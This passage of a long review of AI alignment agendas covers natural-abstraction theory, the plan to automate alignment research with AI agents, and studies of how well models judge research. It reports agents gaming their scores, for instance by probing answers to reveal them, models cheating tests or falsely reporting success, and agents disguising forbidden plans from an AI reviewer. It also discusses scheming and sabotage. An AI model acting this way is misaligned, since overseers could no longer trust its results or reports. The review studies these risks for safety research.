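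Wentworth did not accept the objection about variables. In his view, physical influences are local, and this gives every mind a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches. One reviewer replied that describing a large group of particles by their centre of mass seemed perfectly reasonable, although it mixes variables from many patches. Neither persuaded the other, and Wentworth's answer still lacks a rule for which descriptions are allowed.

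They also disagreed about rigour. Wentworth thought that researchers should formalize an idea only once they have found the right way to do so, and that academics spend too much effort making their work easy to defend. He had run some simple checks on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, but thought it was hard to know whether an experiment measured the right thing while the details of the theory were unsettled. That is a fair reason to delay a decisive test, but it also means that anyone can blame a bad result on the measurement until the theory is finished.

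### Do separately trained networks learn the same things?

Jenner and colleagues collected evidence from researchers who had studied this question without Wentworth's theory, and it was mixed. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Researchers can often match up the internal representations of two networks. But Li and colleagues (2014) found features in some networks that had no counterpart in others, and McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found that separately trained copies of the language model BERT behaved differently on new kinds of task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) found that networks trained on an algebra problem learned different representations in different orders, even when the networks had the same design and saw the data in the same order.

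Animals show a similar pattern. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to edges at a particular angle. These neurons form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex of some species but not others.

Shallow Review's summary of the field, *Natural abstractions*, lists *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, among the agenda's outputs. The hypothesis is that networks trained in different ways are converging on one shared representation of reality. One objection to treating such convergence as support for Wentworth is that current networks all learn from photographs, text and code that people made, so they may converge because their training data has the same source.

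None of these results is strong evidence for or against the hypothesis, because it is compatible with many different outcomes. Claim 1a allows two networks to learn different parts of the same set, so finding a feature in only one of them doesn't refute the hypothesis. Nobody had specified exactly which minds it covers, either. For a sharper test, researchers could compare networks with different designs and different kinds of training data, and state in advance which concepts the networks should and should not share. One reader of the review suggested that, since the hypothesis is about what minds learn, its supporters should work out theoretically which abstractions a learner could acquire with realistic amounts of data and computation.

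### Natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell then moved to a definition that other people could prove theorems about. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain what it observes. A natural latent is one that accounts for everything two observations have in common and can be worked out from either one alone.

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six half the time. We roll it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The first set of rolls helps us predict the second, because many sixes in the first suggest many in the second. But once we know which kind of die it is, the first set no longer helps us predict the second. We can also be almost certain which kind it is from either set alone, since a fair die gives about 167 sixes and a loaded one about 500. These two properties make the kind of die a natural latent.

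Let X₁ and X₂ be the two sets of rolls and Λ the latent. I(A; B | C) is the number of bits of information that A gives about B when we already know C. Λ is a natural latent with error ε if

I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≤ ε, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≤ ε and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≤ ε

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) explains why this matters for translation between minds. If two agents make the same predictions but explain them with different latents, one agent can guarantee that its latent is translatable into the other's terms if and only if that latent is natural. The paper also gives reasons to expect minds to learn natural latents. A mind with limited capacity should favour the smallest variable that connects its observations, and a mind coping with missing data should favour what it can learn from several sources. But these are intuitions about what learning tends to do, so claim 1 still has no theorem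 to support it.

The definition resolves the complaint about infinite limits because it allows for small errors in finite systems. The other two gaps remain, since someone still has to choose X₁ and X₂, and the guarantee covers information but not how much work a translation would take.

### A $500 conjecture

Wentworth and Lorell had two versions of the definition, and the one above is the stochastic version. The deterministic version replaces its last two conditions with a stronger one, that each observation leaves almost no uncertainty about Λ. Suppose the die is loaded by an unknown amount, and let Λ be the chance of a six, written to ten decimal places. After 1,000 rolls, the next 1,000 add only about half a bit of information about Λ, so Λ roughly meets the stochastic conditions. But 1,000 rolls determine only the first digit or two and leave about 29 bits of uncertainty in the rest,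 so Λ fails the deterministic condition. Rounding Λ helps, but if we round too far, it no longer captures everything the two sets of rolls share.

In April 2025, they conjectured that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is also a deterministic one whose error is at most a modest multiple of the original's, and they offered $500 for a proof. They wanted this result because deterministic latents make the theory of translation much simpler, but might leave out many realistic cases if the conjecture is false.

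Four months later they closed the competition with a proof of their own, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025). They expected nearly all their later work on the subject to build on it, and planned to mostly stop using stochastic latents. *Natural Latents*, which appeared two weeks later, uses the deterministic version.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had been about to try for the prize, but they studied the proof instead, hoping to improve its numbers. After about 20 hours they found that one step was wrong, and they then spent several days making sure (Harwood and Gillen, 2026, *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*).

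The faulty step came from an earlier post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (2025). The post replaces a latent with a new one drawn at random using X₁ or X₂ alone, and claims that the error grows at most ninefold. To prove this, Wentworth and Lorell shrank all the errors until they could use an approximation that holds when two probability distributions are nearly equal. But shrinking two probabilities together doesn't make them nearly equal in the sense required. If we divide 0.2 and 0.1 by a million, the gap becomes tiny, but one is still twice the other.

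Harwood and Gillen had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and with Lorell's help they found cases where it grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical searches and attributed them to rounding errors. Gillen and Harwood had also suspected rounding errors until they redid the calculation with far more precise arithmetic. Within days, Wentworth and Lorell estimated an over 80% chance that this was "a fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory".

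In Lakatos's terms, the counterexample was local because it refuted a lemma but not the conjecture. At the end of October, Lorell rescued the lemma by measuring error differently. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) proves that, with the new measure, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the old errors. Lorell acknowledged not knowing whether this was the right measure. Without an independent reason to prefer it, choosing a measure because it makes the theorem true would be a retreat, much like redefining "polyhedron" to save Euler's formula.

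Harwood and Gillen kept looking for a counterexample to the original conjecture. The worst case they found had a deterministic error about 1.82 times the stochastic one, which suggested the conjecture was true. They nearly proved it for one simple family of cases but had no promising approach to the rest, and they wondered whether an automated theorem prover would solve it in the next year or two.

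Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell published a proof after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and shows that the total deterministic error is at most 1,771 times the total stochastic error. One reader who had written a separate formal statement of the conjecture confirmed that the proof covered that version too.

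The conjecture is therefore true, but a factor of 1,771 guarantees very little. If X₁ and X₂ each have two possible values and the total stochastic error is 0.001 bits, the result guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 1.771 bits. A latent that never changes explains nothing, yet its error is at most 1 bit. Other contributors, also using AI, later reduced the factor to 96, which would lower the bound in this example to 0.096 bits. They also showed that the factor can't be lower than about 1.95, so Harwood and Gillen had not found the worst case. Lorell considered the proof too ugly to write out in prose, and he next wanted a smaller factor and a proof that people could learn something from.

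### A second prize and a likely counterexample

In May 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered another $500 for a proof of a stronger conjecture. Under this conjecture, any two observations have a single variable that holds approximately all the information they share, with an error no more than a small multiple of the error allowed for each shared piece. They were also willing to consider paying for a counterexample.

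A reader, Grisha Pochuev, gave a simple counterexample in which X₁ is a random string of n bits and X₂ is a copy that gets completely erased with a small probability ε. Each bit counts as shared, with an error of ε, because X₂ nearly always contains it. But a variable that holds all n bits has an error of n × ε, since an erasure loses all of them at once. Pochuev argued that if ε is small enough, no other choice of variable avoids this problem, so no fixed multiple of ε bounds the error for every n. An earlier reader had sketched a similar argument and suggested fixing the problem by letting the permitted error grow with the amount of information shared. The prize announcement does not record an award.

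### What it cost to criticize the theory

In their 2023 review, Jenner and colleagues explained that vague claims are laborious to criticize because, when a claim has many slightly different readings, "giving a strong critique requires disproving each one of these versions". They therefore specified the readings themselves. They were the first to write full proofs of the telephone theorem and one other result, about a year and a half after Wentworth published the results. In another post, Wentworth had left the mathematical details for a future mathematician to clean up, and the reviewers observed that no one had done so.

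When critics write an agenda down themselves, its creator can always say he meant something else. The reviewers largely avoided this by checking with Wentworth first, and he accepted most of their account. But they still spent some of their effort on parts of the theory he no longer relied on. He told them that his argument connecting the second theorem to abstractions had failed, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the connection was false. His reply also showed that he had meant his proof sketches as rough guides to a future theory of finite systems, which one reviewer had not realized from the posts.

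One of the three reviewers later wrote that they stood by the criticisms but were unsure how much the review had achieved. Interest in natural abstractions had fallen, but the review may have had little to do with that. The reviewer thought Wentworth's writing had been wildly more optimistic than their own view, and regretted that their long, comprehensive review had not made this disagreement clear. If they were writing it now, they would concentrate on a few key points.

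Harwood and Gillen had a much easier task because they didn't have to reconstruct anything, and nobody could dismiss their numerical counterexample as a misreading of the theorem. But critics can only work this way on the parts of a theory that its builders choose to state exactly. One contributor to the 2026 proof said that the problem was a fun challenge but not particularly important to the wider agenda. Neither prize was for testing the claims that matter most for alignment, which are that AI systems learn our concepts and that we could recognize those concepts.

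## Automating alignment research: testing a plan through stand-ins

Language models helped David Lorell prove a conjecture, and a computer could check every step of the proof. A more ambitious plan is to have AI systems do most alignment research, including the parts that no computer can check. Jan Leike proposed a version of this plan in 2022 while at OpenAI, and in 2023 he and Ilya Sutskever made it the basis of OpenAI's Superalignment programme. Researchers at Anthropic, including Leike, have since run experiments on it.

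*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a typical form of the plan. Developers build an AI agent, Agent 0, and confirm that it isn't scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). They use many copies of Agent 0 to study how to align a more capable Agent 1 and to gather evidence that Agent 1 isn't scheming either. Agent 1 then does the same for Agent 2, and people hand over more of the research each time. Like the argument for iterated amplification, this is an induction, so one bad step can undermine every later one.

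The plan leaves the agents to find an alignment method, and it has other gaps. Developers want agents that do alignment research as well as the best human experts, but the experts disagree about which existing research is good. Nobody has a reliable way to train an agent on research that people can't grade. The plan also rests on the conjecture that a safe automated researcher is easier to build than a safe superintelligence, and that the researcher could then help people build the superintelligence. Nobody has shown how to turn a large body of research into a justified decision to deploy the next agent.

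Critics have examined the process by which the agents are supposed to produce alignment methods, because a breaker can't tell a failure story about methods that don't exist yet.

### What has to go right

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended the plan, and listed many ways it could fail, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He calls the goal an "alignment MVP", after Leike's phrase "minimum viable product", meaning AI that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an alignment MVP, which is no harder, and use it to finish the job faster. If they could not, they might still be able to build an alignment MVP and succeed with its help.

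The plan depends on three of the claims he examines: that AI systems can produce research of this quality, that someone can tell whether it is good, and that the systems will not withhold or sabotage it. Even if all three hold, developers could fail by running out of time or spending too little on the work.

Carlsmith spends the least time on the first claim. He expects that any AI capable of escaping human control could also do top-level alignment research, so developers would probably have such systems for at least a while before a disaster. One commenter thought a million fast-thinking, ruthless AIs might find it easier to seize power than to do good alignment research. Carlsmith accepted that this was possible but was more concerned with other cases.

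The second claim is harder to defend. Even an AI with no hostile aims may tell its evaluators what they want to hear, or cheat on the test they set. Sometimes the evaluators may be unable to judge its work. Carlsmith separates judging the work itself from judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of its authors' reputation and the review it went through. Similarly, developers might train an AI on physics problems of difficulty level 1 and test it at level 2. The result would be evidence of how well it does at level 3, which they can't grade.

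How much trouble this causes depends on the research. Some projects only have to improve a number. Others resemble biology or physics, where experiments keep exposing mistakes, and people have a good record of evaluating such work. Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which neither experiments nor proofs can settle. His main examples are philosophy and predictions about the distant future. Many failure stories about superhuman AI are also conceptual in this sense. He hopes that developers can automate experimental research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest.

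Scheming would undermine much of this. A scheming AI could plant errors, hold back its best ideas, or behave well on easy problems so that people trust it with hard ones. The systems developers want to use may not scheme, or developers may be able to detect and prevent it. Otherwise, they would have to get good research out of a system that is working against them. Carlsmith finds that option quite scary, and it would probably require very reliable ways to judge the research itself.

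### Objections to the plan

One objection is that the plan is circular, because an AI that people can trust with alignment research is already aligned. Carlsmith answers that this AI only needs to be about as capable as the best human researchers. A superintelligence would be more likely to scheme, better at corrupting the evidence from tests, and harder to supervise. Aligning the research AI is therefore easier than aligning a superintelligence, but it could still be hard.

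One commenter suspected an unintentional "shell game" about which work people must do before the alignment MVP exists and which work the MVP does afterwards. The research may be too slow if it still needs people, but without them the AI must be trustworthy enough to make and carry out long-term plans. Carlsmith replied that readers could assume the more demanding version. This repairs the plan, because it commits him to a specific version that is harder to defend.

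Another objection is that a person can usually verify a gap that an AI points out in a paper, but it is much harder to verify an AI's report that nothing is missing. The commenter who raised this had already seen language models flatter him by failing to mention a serious confusion in his work. Carlsmith thought AI companies would face a similar problem when they asked an AI for, say, a better network design, and would have strong commercial reasons to solve it.

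That comparison is limited. A company can build the new network and measure whether it is better. If it wastes a training run, it can try again, but a flaw in a safety argument might lead it to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith makes this point himself, and he agreed with another commenter that alignment research may be inherently harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable. This is one reason he considers it extremely important to be able to slow AI development.

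### Wrong answers from honest agents

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that even AI agents with no intent to deceive could produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong.

Their argument starts with tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on a current model reveals about a future one. If developers train agents on people's judgements of their work on these tasks, the agents learn to produce work that people approve of, and the remaining errors are those that people tend to miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, which reviewers won't be looking for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

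Developers can also make mistakes when they combine results. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the next agent is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2¹⁰ to 1), and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten depend on the same assumption about how models work, so that they are right or wrong together, they count as only one result. The odds are then 2 to 1, and the chance of scheming is still 33%. Developers who treated these papers as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of more than 300, even if every paper were careful and honest.

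Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones, because copies of a model share training and tend to make the same mistakes. They also note that when developers set impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but the worry is about harder tasks, where they can't.

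In most sciences, later experiments correct errors like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to give it up. But developers who wrongly conclude that an agent is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is. Their argument shows that ruling out scheming isn't enough, so defenders of the plan now have to explain how to judge individual results and how to combine them.

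They see two possible ways to make agents reliable at such tasks. Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, but they would need a way to check that it did. An agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, for example, may learn nothing about honesty that those tests miss. Developers could also use scalable oversight, such as debate, to help people judge the hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues object that existing methods don't explain how to combine uncertain results that depend on one another.

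### Tests where someone knows the answer

To test any of this today, researchers need a task that the supervisor can't judge but somebody else can. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data, or questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. The second approach is usually called sandwiching, because the AI's ability falls between that of its supervisors and that of the experts who grade the result. For example, people with no medical training might use an AI to answer medical questions, and doctors would then check whether a new supervision method had helped those people.

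Barnes and Christiano's physics debates were similar in that the judges found the physics hard but the experimenters knew the answers. If a method fails in such a test, there is little reason to expect it to work on a superhuman AI. Success is weaker evidence, because an AI more capable than every expert may make mistakes that no expert would recognize.

Weak-to-strong training replaces the human supervisor with a small AI model. Collin Burns, who had earlier developed CCS, introduced the test with colleagues at OpenAI in 2023. A weak model, the teacher, labels a set of examples, and gets some of them wrong. Researchers then train a stronger model, the student, on those labels. The hope is that the student will use what it already knows to do better than its teacher. To measure this, they also train a copy of the student on the correct labels and calculate the performance gap recovered, or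 PGR:

PGR = (student with weak labels − teacher) / (student with correct labels − teacher)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. If the student trained on the teacher's labels is right 70% of the time, it has recovered half of the gap:

PGR = (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the bad labels did not hurt the student's performance.

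Burns and colleagues acknowledged that the test differs from the real problem in important ways. A future AI may be very good at predicting what people will say after learning from so much human writing, so it could copy people's mistakes more easily than today's students copy a small model's. Such an AI would be what the ELK report calls a human simulator. Current models' training data also includes examples of people doing many of the test tasks, but nobody can provide examples of superhuman work. Finally, researchers need the correct labels to calculate PGR, and they would not have them in the real case.

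### Nine automated researchers and a score

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents tried to improve weak-to-strong training. The teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was a PGR of 0.23.

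Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem in parallel. Each could propose ideas, train models, and read what the others had found. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they reached a PGR of 0.97. With the accuracies in the example above, this would raise the student from 64.6% to 79.4%. According to Anthropic, the work cost about $18,000.

One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, began with CCS. Farquhar and colleagues had proved that CCS can't distinguish the truth from other equally consistent features. The agent's method also used the teacher's labels, and gave more weight to examples on which the labels and the CCS probe agreed.

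The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they didn't need the teacher.
- On coding questions, they worked out which programs came from the same language model, and which models' programs were usually right. They also simply ran the programs to see whether they worked.
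- They trained the same method many times from different random starting points, kept the model with the best score, and used it to train the next one.
- They changed their answer to a single test question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block the old ones. Limiting how often an agent could check its score helped only when the limit was as strict as around ten checks in hundreds of hours.

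Because the agents could check their scores as often as they liked, the 0.97 is less reliable than a score on a test they had never used. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the agents' methods on the mathematics and coding tasks, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the strongest methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The method improved the result by only half a point, which could easily have been chance.

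Wen and colleagues suspected they had not found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge. They may be right, but defenders can nearly always explain a failed proxy experiment this way. Wen and colleagues also acknowledged that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

The experiment is good evidence that AI can produce useful research when someone supplies a score to improve. It is much weaker evidence that people can evaluate such research when there is no score. Wen and colleagues argue that designing good measures is now the main bottleneck. They also note that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would help with problems that have no score, so the task was well chosen. But the agents' tricks show what could go wrong when the measure is flawed and nobody has the correct answers.

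### Ten failures that researchers can measure

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which they asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery and help with harmful requests. They chose failures that public tests can measure, partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automated researchers are dangerous where flawed human judgement lets errors through. The study therefore does not test the most disputed part of the plan.

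For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes. Its score combined three to five tests and was zero if any one of them showed no improvement. The researchers also kept one test secret and had another AI interview the trained models in new situations.

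The top-scoring methods did better than the untrained model on the secret test for all ten failures. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison.

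The study's blog version has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but it also gives some less flattering details. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly made a model less capable, but their check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. The models became worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by between 9.5 and 12 points in five of them. A developer might not accept that loss, which matters because a safety method has to be competitive.

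Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI reviewing its proposals. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. These agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so the result is weak evidence about deliberate sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

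The agents' lack of variety supports the worry about shared mistakes. On flattery, 98% of their methods followed the same earlier paper, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general kind of training. In the April experiment, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few, improved more slowly than agents that started in different directions, and ended with a lower PGR. But in the August study, the variety of the agents' ideas had no clear link to their scores. A lack of variety could also lead readers of a safety assessment to mistake many similar studies for independent ones.

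In a trial closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. After about 60 hours, the best version Sonnet produced scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, using only about 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But Sonnet was working to raise the score on that same audit, so the result doesn't show how the model would do on problems the audit misses.

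### Can researchers and models recognize a good proposal?

When no test can settle whether research is good, somebody has to judge it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models judge proposals for experimental projects in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal got independent scores from four of the researchers, who then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

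Baig and colleagues asked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers who had not joined the same discussion. Guesses would match about 50% of the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion therefore didn't make people agree more in general. It seems to have helped only when they ended up strongly confident, and that figure comes from just 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues analysed the discussions and found that some disagreements had simple causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. But more careful reading won't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would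 work, or the 21% that came from different views of what makes a project valuable.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals on which a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. This left 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. They estimated that other researchers would agree with the preference 77% of the time. The estimate combines scores from different people, because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

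The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, narrowly better than chance. Every other model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Fable 5 scored 48% when it used little reasoning, so more reasoning seems to have helped. Models also tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to focus on this. On the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time.

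Some readers objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could discuss their scores and the models couldn't. Without discussion, though, the researchers agreed hardly more than they would have by chance. A defender of the study accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their scores. Another reader argued that neither the researchers nor the models had evaluated the proposals carefully. By this reader's calculation, the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models had used little computation and couldn't search the web.

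A more basic limit is that nobody carried out the projects, so TASTE measures only whether models share researchers' preferences, and the researchers could all be wrong in the same way. The 77% figure also applies only to pairs that Baig and colleagues chose because one researcher had a clear and confident favourite. The table suggests that for an ordinary pair, one researcher's preference barely predicts another's.

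Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to be enough to do well on TASTE. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but scored near chance on it. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Baig and colleagues found it difficult to compare the models.

### Approving flawed experiments

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of whether models can identify if a planned experiment could test its hypothesis. They took 1,099 papers submitted to a major machine learning conference, few of them about safety, and removed the results, leaving only the plans. Reviewers had rated 641 of the papers as sound and 458 as unsound. Twelve models judged the plans, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject any plan that wasn't clearly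 strong.

| Prompt | Unsound plans approved | Sound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.0% | 91.8% |
| Strict | 19.9% | 36.2% |

These are averages across the models. The strict prompt made the models reject more plans of every kind. GPT-5.4, the most accurate model with the standard prompt, rejected every plan with the strict one.

We can use the averages to calculate how much a verdict should change our confidence in a plan. Suppose half of all plans are sound. If a typical model approves a plan under the standard prompt, the chance that the plan is sound rises only from 50% to 55%, since 91.8 / (91.8 + 74.0) ≈ 0.55. A rejection is more informative, raising the chance that the plan is unsound to 76%. Under the strict prompt, an approval is more informative, raising the chance that the plan is sound to 65%, while a rejection raises the chance that it is unsound to only 56%.

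The reviewers had seen the finished papers, so their ratings may partly reflect results that the models weren't given. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans that these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each plan, so the study can't show how well people do at the same task. Newer models may do better.

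GPT-5.4 could still detect an obvious flaw. When Ho and colleagues changed 100 sound plans so that the experiment no longer matched the hypothesis, the model's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It was much less sensitive to subtler flaws, which would matter most in a safety assessment.

TASTE and SoundnessBench tested verdicts on plans for particular experiments, not on whole research agendas. Verdicts on an unfinished agenda are probably even less reliable, because it leaves people much more to guess. A researcher who finds such an agenda promising or hopeless may only be reporting an expectation that an equally experienced colleague doesn't share. Asking an AI for a second opinion doesn't yet help much, especially if its answer depends on how strict the prompt is. The most useful thing a researcher or an AI can offer is a specific flaw, because other people can check whether it is real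 without trusting the judgement of whoever found it.

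## What the cases have in common and where they differ

No critic has refuted any of the seven agendas outright, but criticism has changed most of them. The table gives the most consequential criticism of each, and two for natural abstractions because their outcomes were so different. "Replacement" means that researchers gave up a component and substituted another.

| Agenda | Component attacked | Kind of attack | Response | Time taken |
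|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | Splitting questions gives people access to what the AI has learned | Counterexample | Replacement: imitative generalization, with amplification as one part | About two years (2016–2018) for Christiano to change his mind |
| Debate | An honest debater can find the error in a false argument | Counterexample from a proxy experiment | Repair: two new games | Three years, then five (2020–2025) |
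| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | Training on people's labels can favour an honest reporter | Counterexample | Replacement: a search for explanations of networks | One to two years (2021–2023) |
| ARC's explanations | Some of a network's behaviour can count as brute fact | Demand for a definition | Retreat to a more general goal, then repair | Retreat almost at once, repair after about a year (2025–2026) |
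| Agent foundations | A theory of ideal reasoning will help people build safe AI | Challenge to relevance | No change for years, then MIRI ranked research below policy | Over seven years (2016–2024) |
| Natural abstractions: the theory | The theorems apply to finite systems | Demand for definitions and proofs | Repair: natural latents | About two years (2023–2025) |
| Natural abstractions: a proof | A lemma about redrawing a latent | Refuted conjecture | Concession, then a new proof of the main conjecture | Days to concede, under a year to prove (2025–2026) |
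| Automated alignment research | People can judge the agents' research and combine it correctly | Failure story and proxy experiments | No change to the plan; one study kept to failures that tests can measure | Months (2026) |

Researchers responded fastest when the criticized part of their agenda was an exact statement. Wentworth and Lorell conceded within days that their lemma was probably wrong, because anyone could repeat the calculation. The doubt about the relevance of MIRI's research mattered far more for safety, but it isn't clear that MIRI ever responded to it, since MIRI gave a lack of time as its reason for changing priorities.

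The components of an agenda that are easiest to refute may be the ones that matter least. Debate is the main exception. Its critics watched people play the debate game and found an exact flaw in a claim the whole plan depended on. Most other proxy experiments changed little, because defenders of the plan being tested could blame the participants, the models or the measurements.

In several cases, including debate, ELK and ARC's work on explanations, the critics were insiders. Outsiders often had to work out what the plan was before they could criticize it.

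Seven agendas are too few for firm conclusions, and they are not a random sample. An idea abandoned in its first week because of a good objection would never have become well known enough to appear in the table, so these cases probably make criticism look less effective than it is.

### What one counterexample is worth

How much a counterexample should lower our confidence in an agenda depends on how many completions it rules out. A simple model illustrates this, with invented numbers. Suppose an agenda has probability p of having a completion that works, and at most one completion does. A counterexample then rules out completions that held a share f of that probability. By Bayes' rule,

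new probability = p(1 − f) / (1 − pf)

The numerator is the probability left for the surviving completions. The denominator is the probability of everything the counterexample hasn't ruled out, including the possibility that no completion works.

If p is 0.3, a counterexample with f = 0.8 lowers the probability to 0.06/0.76, or about 0.08. One with f = 0.1 lowers it only to 0.27/0.97, or about 0.28. About 15 of these smaller counterexamples, each removing a tenth of what was left, would lower the probability as much as the large one. This is why Demski's advice to look for an objection that covers many similar plans makes sense.

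An agenda is unfalsifiable in practice if every finding anyone could realistically obtain has an f near 0. Favourable results then can't support it either. Our confidence before a test should equal the confidence we expect to have, on average, afterwards, so a test that couldn't lower our confidence couldn't raise it either.

The model leaves out a lot. The value of f is a judgement, because nobody can list an agenda's completions, and it is often what people disagree about. Yudkowsky and Christiano would have given very different values of f for the calculation of 14 million checks. The objection may also be mistaken. If there is an even chance that the large counterexample fails, and its failure would restore the original 0.3, the new probability is about 0.19. If several completions could work, losing some of them lowers the probability less.

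The value of f also depends on what "works" means. The human simulator rules out most ELK proposals if a proposal has to work for every possible network, but perhaps far fewer if it only has to work for the networks that companies train.

Finally, the list of completions is fixed in the model, but in practice criticism can add to it. The obfuscated arguments problem, for example, led researchers to versions of debate that nobody had considered in 2018. A criticism can therefore lower confidence in an agenda at first and raise it a few years later.

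### Are predictions of catastrophe unfalsifiable too?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the same complaint about the danger that alignment research is meant to prevent, in a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company with a commercial interest in automation. That interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't refute the argument.

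The book predicts that AI trained by methods like today's will develop preferences very different from ours and, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. Barnett and colleagues object that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", though they don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its motives, since developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker's homemade cookies are part of a plot to poison the office, which is possible but which nobody should believe without specific evidence.

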